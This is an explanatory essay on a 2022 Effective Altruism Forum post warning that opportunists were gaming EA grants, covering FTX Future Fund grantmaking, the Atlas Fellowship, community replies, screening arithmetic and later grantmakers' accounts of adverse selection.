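# "The Vultures Are Circling": a 2022 warning about people gaming effective altruist grants

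## What did the post say, and what money was it about?

"The Vultures Are Circling" is a short post that a pseudonymous newcomer, CitizenTen, published on 6 April 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with given resources. CitizenTen claimed that EA grants had become so large and so easy to get that they were starting to attract people who only pretended to share the funders' aims to get money. CitizenTen called these opportunists "vultures".

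CitizenTen wrote about EA grants in general and named only one programme, the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship for school students. Regular readers of the forum in April 2022 did not need to be told that the movement had recently become rich.

### Where the money came from

EA began with very little money. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who helped found the movement, described its early days in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). In 2013, about a dozen people worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of EA's first organisations, in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's. The centre's first salaries were £15,000 a year, and it could pay them only because MacAskill had lent it £7,000, his entire life savings.

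Two fortunes changed that. The first belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through a foundation called Open Philanthropy. It was making grants of $200 million to $300 million a year by 2017. The second belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who set out at 20 to earn as much as possible and give it away, and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), a rough estimate published that July by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the movement, put the money committed to EA at about $46 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of it and the FTX team for $16.5 billion. The total could easily have been wrong by $10 billion, and 80,000 Hours warned that the value of FTX could fall by 80% in a market crash.

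Actual giving was far smaller, around $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the stock. 80,000 Hours called the surplus of money over people a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with round, partly invented numbers. In 2015, a stock of $10 billion could yield $200 million a year indefinitely. Employing 30% of the movement's 2,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $75 million, leaving $125 million a year with nobody to spend it on. By 2021, a stock of $50 billion could yield $1 billion a year, while employing 30% of 7,500 people would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million. According to 80,000 Hours, the ability to evaluate grants was among the skills in shortest supply.

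By May 2022, MacAskill had cited an estimate that Bankman-Fried alone was worth $24 billion. Donors would have to give away about $2 billion a year to spend just the investment return on all the movement's money. MacAskill wrote that EA's culture would have to adapt, with less emphasis on frugality and on long desk research before small or medium-sized grants, and more on paying for projects to find out whether they worked. Bankman-Fried's fortune was gone by November, when FTX went bankrupt, as Gamboa reported in *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022).

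Much of the FTX money went to longtermist causes. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, distinguishes it from strong longtermism, the view that this is *the* key priority of our time. The weaker view is enough to justify large grants for work on engineered pandemics or the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

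### How the Future Fund gave it out

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as the longtermist grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation, with Bankman-Fried as its main donor. Nick Beckstead was chief executive, and the other three team members were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. They planned to give at least $100 million in the first year and said they could in principle give up to $1 billion. The fund was on course to supply as much as 40% of all longtermist EA grants in 2022, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022).

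The Future Fund team treated 2022 as an experiment in giving away large amounts of money. By the middle of the year, they had made 262 grants and investments through three channels, worth about $132 million in total, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022).

One was a three-week open call, which the team advertised heavily on Twitter. Anyone could apply through a form that the team had tried to make quick and easy, and the team aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. The call closed on 21 March, about two weeks before CitizenTen's post. It drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4% of them.

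The team's favourite channel was regranting, in which outside individuals get a budget and recommend grants from it, with light checks by the main funder. The reasoning was that a large funder does not hear of the best opportunities, while a well-connected person in the field may know exactly who needs $20,000 and why. The FTX Future Fund began with 21 regrantors and did not publish their names. In early April, in the same weeks that CitizenTen was writing, it expanded the programme to more than 100 people with discretionary budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Several dozen more could recommend grants without having a budget. The fund set aside over $100 million for the trial. It paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later backed the projects they had started.

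Fund staff screened each recommendation mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. They approved one in less than 24 hours so that a law student with a pending offer from a law firm could choose to work on biosecurity policy instead. The regrantor, who often knew the recipient, judged whether he or she was sincere, which none of the staff's checks primarily tested.

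Staff initiated the remaining grants themselves. These were few and large, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another longtermist grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | For AI | Under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 ($11M) | 110 |
| Open call | 69 | about $26M | 15 ($5M) | 6 |
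| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 ($5M) | 3 |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 ($20M) | 119 |

Beckstead and colleagues rounded the amounts, so the columns do not add up exactly. AI received the most grants, but EA itself, which includes conferences and student groups, received more money ($34 million). Many of the AI grants went to people at the start of their careers. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer course on machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students, and more than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety.

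Grants under $50,000 made up nearly half of the fund's awards but totaled only about $2 million, while 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million. If opportunists had taken every small grant, the fund would have lost less than 2% of its money. Regrantors made almost all of the small grants, and a stranger could not look up who the regrantors were, so the easy $10,000 that CitizenTen heard people boast about may have come from somewhere else. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate, donor-supported fund with a similar name, also made many small longtermist grants.

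### The Atlas Fellowship

CitizenTen named only one programme, the Atlas Fellowship, which was three days old. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder had announced it on 3 April in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022). It offered about 100 talented students aged 14 to 19, from anywhere in the world, a $50,000 scholarship and an all-expenses-paid summer programme. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy each gave the fellowship $5 million. Open Philanthropy's grant was part of its effort to enlarge the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks.

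The founders wanted to free students from the kind of behaviour that CitizenTen thought the money would encourage. They wrote in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* that much of the world's talent is stuck in high school, "rowing to get into Harvard" or otherwise trying to prove academic ability to admissions officers. With $50,000, a student could stop performing for others and start on something that mattered. But a student first has to win the $50,000, which is also an admissions contest. One reader of the announcement suggested that the $500 the fellowship paid to anyone who nominated a successful candidate might tempt people to praise students who were not very good. An organiser replied that nominations were only a way to spread the word and played no part in the selection.

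CitizenTen slightly overstated the case by describing the scholarship as having "no strings attached". The organisers called it professional development funding, meant for things like tuition, travel, textbooks or living costs during an unpaid internship. They held it in trust until the student turned 18, but the student could then take it as a lump sum. The organisers cut the scholarship to $10,000 for the second year, which they advertised in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. By November 2023 they were closing the programme, according to the forum's topic page *Atlas Fellowship*.

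### What CitizenTen argued

CitizenTen began with the size of grants to very young people and called the funding situation "insane". The examples were 16-year-olds with more money than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with six- or seven-figure grants. CitizenTen claimed to know of such cases personally but gave no names. The 16-year-olds cannot have been Atlas fellows, because applications were still open.

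CitizenTen thought there were good reasons for these grants, did not mean to "knock" them, and wanted more of this kind of risk-taking. In CitizenTen's view, ordinary institutions avoid risk too much, and EA was right to behave differently.

According to CitizenTen, word of the money had spread. The post reported a "worrying tone" in "many internet circles" and gave four examples. One person said they had only needed to pretend to care about some cause to get paid. Another said they were not an effective altruist but could act like one, because $10,000 would be useful for other plans. A third found it ridiculous that a 16-year-old had received so much from people who were supposed to be effective. The last said that anyone who would "mouth the words community building" (EA's term for recruiting and supporting new members) got bags of money thrown at them. The first two remarks describe pretence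 outright, and the last comes close. The third speaker was complaining about waste and may not have intended to apply. CitizenTen did not link to any of these conversations, and conceded in the comments that the evidence was hearsay and anecdote.

CitizenTen explained this with Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, people optimise for the measure and it stops tracking what it was meant to track. A grantmaker cannot observe whether an applicant cares about preventing pandemics, only whether the applicant talks about pandemics, has read the right books and has perhaps run a student group. When there is little to gain, mostly people who care do these things, so they are a fair guide to motive. Once they lead to $50,000, people who do not care also have a reason to do them, and they become a worse guide. CitizenTen expected the "intrinsically motivated" applicant to give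 way to people who pad their CVs and to the sort of parent who cheats on a preschool entry test to get a child into a better college.

CitizenTen also claimed that servers on the chat service Discord were "springing up" around ways to game the admission process for grants. This is the most serious allegation in the post, because applicants who share what works can learn to imitate sincerity much faster than they could alone. It is also among the least supported, since CitizenTen had "heard of" the servers but did not say how many there were, who used them, or which grants they discussed. CitizenTen gave the Atlas scholarship as a motive, saying that a prize larger than most adults' yearly income would make people drop any hesitation about cheating.

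CitizenTen predicted that grants would on average do less to help people, and that there would be less chance of "right handed tail successes", the rare projects that turn out enormously well. A funder who backs risky projects relies on a few such successes to make up for many failures, so losing even a handful of them could do more harm than losing the money that opportunists pocket. CitizenTen did not explain how they would be lost. An opportunist might take the place of somebody exceptional. Sincere applicants could also play a part, because CitizenTen predicted that people in general would "optimize really hard" to show funders what they thought funders wanted. Someone with a strange and brilliant idea might leave it out of the application and propose something familiar.

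### The reactions CitizenTen warned against

From here a reader might expect a call for tighter controls. CitizenTen listed three "knee jerk reactions" instead, and rejected all of them.

CitizenTen first discussed stricter standards for what gets funded, and called them a "failure mode". CitizenTen argued that the case for high-risk grants was as good as it had been before the opportunists arrived, and that a funder who retreated to safer grants would go back to being one more risk-averse institution.

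CitizenTen was harsher about "purity tests", which would require applicants to prove their loyalty to core EA views. Such tests would cause what CitizenTen called evaporative cooling, in which the members who agree least with a group leave and those who remain are increasingly alike. They would also damage the community's thinking. A movement that values good reasoning cannot make agreement with its consensus a condition of support, and CitizenTen thought trying to do so would be a "death blow" to the way EA worked.

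The last reaction was to fund fewer young people. CitizenTen conceded that giving huge sums to unsupervised 16-year-olds was "a bad PR story waiting to happen", but argued that cutting off their funding would be another retreat from risk and would waste talent. CitizenTen gave the example of Alexander Hamilton, saying he ran a business at 16, sailed from the Caribbean at 17 and was helping to found the United States at 20. Hamilton's case doesn't show how an ordinary 16-year-old would use $50,000, but the ordinary case matters less to a funder betting on rare successes, which is presumably why CitizenTen used the example.

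CitizenTen offered no alternative to these three, only the wish that the community could "somehow solve this now when it's a small problem". Despite the alarming title, CitizenTen wrote in the closing paragraph that the problem "has yet to become an actual problem" and that sincere applicants still far outnumbered the others.

CitizenTen was worried about funders' plans to scale up their giving massively, and expected the "false positive rate" to keep rising no matter how good the interviews were. Strictly speaking, that rate is the share of opportunists who pass a funder's screening, and it would rise if the Discord servers taught people how to pass. But CitizenTen's argument holds even if the rate stays the same, because more opportunists will get through if more of them apply.

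## How did people respond in 2022, and what evidence did they have?

Many of CitizenTen's first readers wanted to know how common the problem was. One commenter objected to the alarmist tone and asked for "more light and less heat", arguing that people dislike cheating so much that discussions of it easily become too emotional to be useful. Another wrote that CitizenTen had given no support for the main claim, and that the forum should not encourage poor standards of reasoning, even in new members.

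Others defended the post. One reader enjoyed the flowery language and pointed out that CitizenTen had explicitly said the problem was not yet real. This reader thought that newcomers already found the forum daunting, and that upvoting complaints about their style made it worse. The reader also thought a plausible claim was enough to justify a post, but agreed that links to examples would have helped.

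CitizenTen apologised for the tone, asked for a better title and said that the behaviour was "not yet very common at all". The evidence was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to". CitizenTen had left out details to protect sources, and accepted that readers were right to be more sceptical as a result. In a milder version of the worry, CitizenTen said that people were getting excited about a cause because it came with easy funding, rather than wanting a grant so that they could work on the cause. Someone who takes up AI safety for that reason may still do the work, unlike the people in the post who said they only had to pretend.

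One critic thought that talking about the problem in this way would make it worse, because the movement was going through a delicate change and alarm tends to cause more alarm. CitizenTen agreed and called the subject "a little bit of an info-hazard", meaning information that can do harm by spreading. Opportunists could learn from the post where the money was, and sincere people could become suspicious of one another.

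Michael Townsend, who had just started working at an EA organisation, feared that suspicion. He often had to explain to friends and family that the people he worked with belonged to separate organisations and cooperated because they shared or respected each other's values. He did not think he could trust them as easily if he had to question their motives. Townsend also wanted more evidence, but he would have been surprised if nobody ever had the conversations CitizenTen described. He thought EA community building might be one of the best-paid jobs open to a student, even in a rich country.

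Readers also disagreed about how much grantmakers would notice. One thought grantmakers were probably aware of the problem but should show that they were and say what they planned to do. The Atlas Fellowship's FAQ did not mention the problem, and teenagers have had little time to do anything that would set sincere applicants apart. This reader also worried that students might stop raising doubts if they merely believed that funders rewarded certain opinions.

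Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the month's posts in *EA Forum Lowdown* (2022), doubted that this warning and others like it had affected "the spending plans already in motion".

### Habryka's "market for lemons"

The most detailed warnings came in May. Oliver Habryka (2022), in *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community [PalmCone memo]*, predicted that money would attract people who were willing to deceive and would make those already in the movement less honest. Habryka ran Lightcone, which operated the discussion site LessWrong and received $2 million from the Future Fund that year. He had written the memo for a private conference of people working on AI alignment and EA community building.

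Habryka compared EA to a growing startup. He argued that founders build up trust while a company is small and use it up as the company grows, because they can no longer tell who believes in the project and who wants a share of the profits. He was not sure how well this described even startups, but he thought EA had reached the later stage. If a stranger came to the next year's EA Global, the movement's main conference, he thought nobody could be confident why.

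Habryka feared that EA was turning into a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Buyers of used cars offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car gets worse and the price falls again. Habryka did not explain in detail how the comparison applied to grants, but in October he described something similar happening with pay. People who had accepted very low salaries felt much worse about them once colleagues who cared less about the mission were earning a lot more.

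Habryka's most specific prediction was that within five years, a substantial fraction of EA's leaders might each be the target of someone working full time to get money, power or status out of them. These people would spend months studying a leader's preferences and drawing flowcharts, then write the proposal or strike up the conversation most likely to work. As evidence, he said that almost every publicly visible billionaire attracts such people, and that he knew some of the details in the case of the investor Peter Thiel. He had also asked academics in competitive fields how much of their lunch conversation was about impressing committees and getting into the right positions. Their estimates ran from 25% to 75%, with a median of about half. The survey was informal, but the answers fit what many academics complain about. They also show that people can put a lot of effort into pleasing funders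 and still do research.

Habryka very tentatively concluded that growing in this way was not worth it. He had noticed the money affecting his own thinking too. He had begun to ask which plans could absorb the money, when he should have been asking which were most likely to succeed.

Some readers thought he underestimated the movement's defences. One argued that a bigger movement also has more people to hold the long conversations that reveal whether someone is sincere, and that anyone clever enough to get a large grant by scheming could earn more in industry. Another thought EA funders were more sceptical than almost any others. Habryka replied that nearly all other nonprofit funders expect people to take very low salaries, and that EA might be the only widely known community that paid well for projects whose value was hard for outsiders to see. Both sides could be right about different people,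 since an experienced engineer could earn more elsewhere than by faking an interest in pandemics, but a student looking for summer money may not have a better-paid option.

When the memo first appeared under MacAskill's essay on funding, Patrick Gruban replied by questioning whether studying a funder was bad. He gave the example of a health charity that wants a recommendation from GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He argued that everyone should want the charity to spend a lot of time working out what GiveWell is looking for, and to change its programmes to produce the evidence. Helen Keller International was more than a century old, and GiveWell recommended its vitamin A programme. Gruban would rather have seen more older organisations like this adapt to EA's standards than have EA start everything from scratch.

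His example works because GiveWell can check the evidence. A charity that sets out only to please GiveWell still has to deliver the vitamins. Gruban acknowledged that longtermist funders often have no such evidence and rely more on whether applicants seem to share their values, which is much easier to fake than a health programme. He wanted funders to find ways to rely less on who was running a project when they judged it.

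A reader called Sophia worried that Habryka's memo, by warning that trust was about to decline, could cause that decline, just as a currency loses value when people expect it to and get rid of it. Others had raised the same worry about CitizenTen's post. Habryka shared the worry and had no great solution.

### Would grift take over?

Later in May, Ben Kuhn went further than Habryka and argued that, without countermeasures, "grift" would grow until it consumed close to 100% of EA funding. He used the word to mean taking the movement's money without sharing its values.

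Kuhn began with a more comforting calculation. If grifters took half the money, EA would do half as much good. That is a tolerable loss in a field where the best projects may be many times better than ordinary ones. But he did not think the share would stay at half:

- Grifters care only about getting money and power, while sincere people also have to think about doing good. Grifters will therefore be better at getting money and power.
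- Once they have some influence, they prefer to work with other grifters, who are less likely to expose them.
- They hide or distort information that would reveal what they are doing, so funders find it harder to tell which projects work.
- Sincere people find all this unpleasant and leave, which raises the proportion of grifters further.

Kuhn based the model on large companies and drew much of it from *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers. In this model, managers who focus on getting promoted advance ahead of those who put the company first. They also try to push out those other managers, whose behaviour they find harder to predict. Senior managers may not notice, because most of what they know comes from the people directly below them. Kuhn gave an example from a friend at a well-known company, where almost everyone thought one group was incompetent because of its manager. Several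 senior people from outside the group signed a memo opposing the manager's promotion. The company rejected the promotion in that round but approved it in the next.

One reader replied that people might get a first grant by saying the right words, but would have to show results to get another. The reader said funders were fast but not careless, and had turned down plenty of people who sincerely shared their aims. The reader could not see how grifters would rise to power, because they would lose their funding if they got no results, and if they got good results it would no longer be clear that they were grifters.

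High rejection rates can limit how many grifters get in. Renewal decisions can stop those who do from gaining more money and influence, but only if the funder can tell good results from bad ones, and Kuhn had argued that grifters would prevent that. When somebody asked which AI safety organisations had found it harder to raise money after poor results, they were told of one research centre and some other cases that were not public. So funders did sometimes cut people off, but outsiders could not check how often.

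The analogy with companies is weakest on how information flows. A chief executive hears about a distant department through a chain of managers, whereas a grantmaker can also ask a grantee's rivals or read complaints on a public forum. One sceptic thought such checks might limit grift to something like 25% of spending, and that anyone who wanted to run a real scam would do better outside EA. But the Future Fund's regranting programme depended on what regrantors told a small staff, which is closer to Kuhn's company.

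Readers said least about sincere people leaving. Several thought the damage would start well before grift reached 100%. One argued that a movement in which half the people were grifters would get almost nothing done, because nobody in it could form an accurate picture of the world. Another pointed out that donors who noticed the problem would stop trusting new organisations and miss some of the best opportunities.

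Other readers objected to dividing people into grifters and everyone else. One wrote that many people start out honest and hard-working and learn to shade the truth when their projects fail. Another worried less about complete outsiders and more that, in any group of ten sincere people, the biggest self-promoter would end up with more influence than the other nine. Somebody had joked to this reader that a few weeks of socialising in Oxford would do more to make EU policy a priority in EA than the same time spent writing on the forum. People can gain influence this way without faking their values, so a test of sincerity would not detect it.

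The journalist Matthew Yglesias suggested that grift could be useful. If members of Congress backed a pandemic prevention bill only to please EA donors, the bill would still pass. A reader called Larks answered that this was an ordinary purchase, like buying a pizza from someone who does not care about your diet. It would be grift if a politician made a speech to please the donors and then voted as he had always intended. This distinction also explains why Gruban's charity is harmless. A funder can tolerate selfish motives when it can check what it is getting, but many longtermist grants pay for research or training whose value may not be clear for years.

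### Sincere people and the money

Six days after CitizenTen's post, George Rosenfeld (2022) published *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, in which he worried about a case where nobody has to pretend. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book about EA, becomes interested, and learns that anyone who starts a longtermist group at the university can get paid for it and fly to conferences around the world. Rosenfeld asked how much time this student would spend looking for flaws in longtermism, and how likely the student would be to walk away with a few doubts.

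An interviewer looking for liars would not catch a student who sincerely believes what he or she says. Rosenfeld cited psychological research showing that people are good at finding reasons for whatever suits them, and that money can alter their moral judgements. He thought this danger was greatest in longtermism because it had the most money in EA, the most complicated philosophy and the weakest feedback on whether projects were working. He had spoken to several student organisers who were not convinced of longtermism but were "following the money". He had also heard people discuss whether to pretend to be in EA for a free trip, though they may have been joking.

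Rosenfeld was also worried about appearances. People, including some committed members of EA groups, had asked him whether his flights to conferences were a good use of charitable money. He still thought most of the spending was probably justified.

MacAskill was more worried that EA would lack ambition, which he thought was the likelier failure. He accepted on 10 May that money could damage the movement's culture and tempt people to believe whatever would get them funding. But he thought most of the embarrassing cases were avoidable mistakes, and that people had distorted some of the stories as they passed them on. As an example of how hard it is to spend large sums well, he cited the Gates Foundation, which gave away about $6 billion a year, less than half of what he estimated its assets were earning. He also thought that criticism pushes people towards caution, because they get blamed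 for wasting money but not for failing to start an organisation that should have existed.

On those grounds, MacAskill thought that people building the EA community should worry much more about missed opportunities than about wasted money, leaving aside the risk of doing harm. Habryka and Kuhn were mostly worried about that risk. They thought that opportunists would damage the movement's ability to trust people and to tell good projects from bad ones, and that a few great successes would not necessarily make up for the damage.

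In a later discussion of criticism of EA, a forum user who thought the movement was "ridiculously inflating" the risk from AI suggested that this was partly because people who believed in the risk had better financial prospects in EA than people who did not. Linchuan Zhang, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought it very plausible that money would have this effect in the future, but did not think it could explain the past. Zhang argued that most leaders of longtermist organisations had cared about AI risk before EA was much of a movement, or had become concerned early, when far more of the money for research and community building went to causes such as global poverty. The other leaders were funders, who were giving the money away.

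Linch's timeline is a good reason to doubt that the leaders adopted their beliefs for money. It does not rule out that money influenced which believers became leaders, or that money makes people slower to change their minds. The timeline also doesn't cover most of the people Rosenfeld was worried about, because they joined after the money arrived.

### What evidence was there?

Kuhn supported his argument with two anecdotes. In one, several people told him they had heard others say you only had to use a few of the right words to get free things. This is third-hand, and it closely resembles a remark CitizenTen had reported a few weeks earlier, so both may come from the same conversations.

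The other anecdote was about someone Kuhn had spoken to directly, who had received substantial funding from one or more very large EA donors. This person admitted that the project was only tenuously connected to the donors' stated priorities. But Kuhn thought the project would do a great deal of good if it succeeded, and did not consider the money wasted. The case suggests that large donors were easy to persuade, but it is a poor example of grift.

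Kuhn vaguely remembered hearing many more examples but could not reconstruct them. He could recall EA expelling only one grifter, an organisation called Intentional Insights. He thought exposing grifters took so much time that EA would struggle to defend itself against more of them.

In April, Charles He offered an anecdote on the other side, writing under Rosenfeld's post that a sceptical person he knew had watched for bad actors at EA Global and had not seen much wrong. He conceded that this person might have missed them. In July, a commenter called Gavin wrote under the Future Fund's update that a former grantmaker had moved on partly because so many people were sucking up to them. This somewhat supports Habryka's prediction, although people who flatter a grantmaker may also care about the cause.

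The only large set of numbers came from the Future Fund's open call, which accepted 4% of more than 1,700 applications. Beckstead and colleagues reported how their first reviewers had scored the applications out of ten:

| First reviewer's score | Share of all applications | Share of these funded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more (some plausibility) | 43% | 9% |
| 6 or more (worth fairly close consideration) | 20% | 18% |

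More than half of the applications scored below 4, and almost none of those got money. A large majority were not very focused on the fund's goals, and the team could reject them quickly. Many others seemed "relatively shoehorned" into the fund's areas of interest. The team had hoped to attract entrepreneurs from outside the movement, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already in EA or already working on the same problems.

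Shoehorned applications show that people tailored their pitches to the funder, as grant applicants do everywhere. The Future Fund had published a list of its interests and invited proposals that matched them. An engineer who had spent years on air filters might sincerely want to build them and still add a paragraph about pandemics to qualify. The team could also count only the attempts that looked awkward, so it would have missed opportunists who had learned from others how to write a convincing application, as CitizenTen feared they would.

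The 4% acceptance rate is evidence against the idea that anyone could get money by saying the right words, at least through the open call, but it does not show that the fund caught opportunists. Beckstead and colleagues rejected applications for being off topic or too vague, and did not report how many they rejected because they doubted the applicant's motives. Suppose that 50 of the 1,700 applicants were opportunists. The acceptance rate could have been 4% whether the fund accepted none of them or ten, but if it accepted ten, about one in seven of its grantees would have been an opportunist.

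The open call also provides little evidence about regranting, which left no similar pool of rejected applicants to count. In a comment on the fund's update, Parker Whitfill suggested revisiting the applications after a few years, including rejected ones, to find out what the fund's decisions had achieved.

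## Would stricter screening have helped?

CitizenTen predicted that the false-positive rate would keep rising no matter how good funders' interviews were. That would happen only if opportunists learned to pass faster than funders learned to spot them. A funder also has to watch the share of funded applicants who are opportunists, which depends on who applies as well as on the screening.

### The arithmetic of a filter

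Let *q* be the share of applicants who are opportunists, *f* the false-positive rate, and *s* the share of sincere applicants who pass. Then:

opportunist share = (*q* × *f*) ÷ (*q* × *f* + (1 − *q*) × *s*)

The table applies this to 1,000 applicants. All the numbers are invented.

| Opportunists among applicants | Sincere who pass | Opportunists who pass | Sincere funded | Opportunists funded | Opportunist share |
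|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 10% | 285 | 5 | 1.7% |
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 40% | 30% | 25% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 40% | 15% | 5% | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| 40% | 15% | 2% | 90 | 8 | 8% |

The filter is the same in the first two rows, but the opportunists' share rises about tenfold because more of them apply. CitizenTen was therefore right to expect trouble even with good interviews, as long as word of the money kept spreading. In the third row, opportunists have also learned what to say, as they might on the Discord servers CitizenTen had heard about, and their share is double that in the second row.

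In the fourth row, the funder becomes twice as strict with everybody. It funds half as many opportunists, which saves money, but also half as many sincere people. Opportunists' share of grantees stays at 18%, because an opportunist is still a third as likely to pass as a sincere applicant. If the worry is about what kind of people fill the movement, as it was for Habryka and Kuhn, rejecting more applicants does not help unless the filter also gets better at telling opportunists from sincere applicants.

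The filter does get better in the last row, but the funder loses 90 more sincere grantees than in the second row while keeping out 32 more opportunists. If we ignore the money saved, this is worth it only if an opportunist does almost three times as much harm as an average sincere grantee does good.

### When bad grants matter

MacAskill used a toy example to argue that a funder can afford many failures. Suppose it makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, and 99 of them achieve nothing. The other reveals a project that could absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's next-best option. That extra good is worth $20 million, twice what the funder spent on all 100 grants.

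The same numbers give a rough idea of how many opportunists such a funder could tolerate. If opportunists displace sincere applicants at random and never produce a success, the expected value falls from $20 million to about $16 million when they make up 18% of grantees, and the grants stop paying for themselves at 50%. This assumes that the funder can recognise a real success, since an opportunist who faked one could get some of the $100 million too.

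In this example, the worst outcome of a grant is that it has no effect. But elsewhere in the essay, MacAskill pointed out that a project meant to do good can cause almost unlimited harm, while a company can usually do no worse than go bankrupt.

In comments on Linch's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Austin Chen, the founder of the funding platform Manifund, and Jeff Kaufman disagreed about how much bad grants should matter. Chen compared longtermist grants to early investments in startups, where an investor is happy to fund 99 duds as long as they don't miss the one Facebook. Kaufman replied that the investor can lose only the money, while a longtermist funder might do harm by paying for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or by supporting someone with poor judgement about dangerous information.

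Chen agreed that this was a real concern and used two made-up sets of 100 projects to show when it would be decisive:

- One project is worth +1000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth about zero. Funding all of them gives +600. A panel that picked only ten would need a 60% chance of including the great one to do as well, even if it avoided all the harmful ones.
- Two projects are worth +1000 each, three are worth −1000 each, and the rest are worth about zero. Funding all of them gives −1000. A filter that stopped the three harmful projects would be worth having even if it also stopped one of the great ones.

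Chen suspected that the world is more like the first set, and that the best projects often don't look good at the start. Chen's earlier company, Manifold, had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for a grant from the blogger Scott Alexander, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator had turned it down. This example supports the claim that good projects can look bad at first, but it can't show how common harmful projects are or how much damage they do.

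Both of Kaufman's examples could be sincere people, who would pass a test for opportunists. But somebody who takes $10,000 and does nothing is one of Chen's zeros. Yitz, a reader of MacAskill's essay, had made a similar point in 2022, arguing that few people would take the money and run, because they could do it only once. Yitz thought apathy was more likely. Thomas Woodside replied that it was easier to do harm than Yitz supposed, for example by competing with a better project, interfering clumsily in politics or making the movement's culture worse.

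Tolerating opportunists can also attract more of them. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) advised new grantmakers to be "somewhat muggable", since they would otherwise miss great opportunities, but to give up a little value to avoid being easy to exploit. If a funder lets opportunists through this year, *q* in the formula above may be higher next year.

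Stein-Perlman also thought most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding excellent projects rather than sorting mediocre ones. Moving $1 million to a project ten times as good as the funder's minimum standard creates $9 million of extra value. Stopping a $1 million grant to a project half as good as the standard saves $500,000, or one-eighteenth as much. By this reasoning, a fund that spent 2022 improving its screening would have been working on the less valuable part of its job, unless the bad grants did real harm. Stein-Perlman warned that many of these points came from reasoning rather than experience.

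### What screening found in practice

Linch is Linchuan Zhang, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grantmaker who had doubted that AI safety leaders came to their beliefs for money. The 2023 post describes applications that the LTFF or another large funder rejected, many of which someone else later funded.

Outside experts identified some of the problems. One academic proposed what sounded like a new line of safety research in a field that none of the LTFF's grantmakers knew. Linch asked a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said it was a common line of inquiry there. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from a rarely heard academic perspective, but an acquaintance in the general field said the applicant's published work lacked rigour.

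Another application was full of buzzwords and came with endorsements from community members. After reading it carefully, Linch and colleagues could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making machine learning more capable. This is perhaps the closest case to what CitizenTen described, although the applicant may have believed that the work would improve safety.

Other applicants had a record with funders. One had produced nothing with an earlier research grant and had not explained why. Others had produced mediocre work, which Linch thought was perhaps the most common reason on the list. Another grantmaker warned of serious problems with one project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Linch heard rumours about another applicant, investigated, and found enough to refuse the grant. Linch said such an investigation might find, for example, credible evidence of plagiarism,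 faked data, broken contracts or harm to colleagues.

In one case, Linch was looking into mild warning signs about an applicant when another funder approved the grant, apparently without the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

These cases do not show how common any of the problems were, because Linch changed details and merged cases to protect the applicants, and chose examples that were interesting or involved a risk of harm. Grantmakers rejected projects mainly because the expected results did not justify the cost. In these cases, the most useful checks were asking people who knew the field and looking at earlier work. No decision depended on an interview about the applicant's values.

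This kind of checking takes time. Linch (2022), in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, had argued that spending more hours on an application would rarely change the decision. Extra time doesn't change the outcome for clearly good or clearly bad grants. Most of the others are only slightly above or below the standard, so a mistake makes little difference. Long investigations make sense for the few that might be very good or very harmful, and only if there is something to find.

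In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) reported that deception was "far less of an issue" than expected during two and a half years at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Hazell found the vast majority of people relatively honest and well-intentioned, though there were "grifters out there". This is one of the few direct accounts by someone who handled applications full time, but Hazell could only count deception that was detected.

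Hazell was more worried about a shortage of grantmakers. By a rough estimate, 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Checking every applicant more closely without hiring more staff would make this worse, which would appear in the table as a lower pass rate for sincere people.

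### Applicants that other funders have turned down

A funder's filter can also look better than it is if other funders have already taken the best applicants. This is adverse selection, which means that the applicants who reach a funder are worse than average, for example because better-informed funders have already rejected them.

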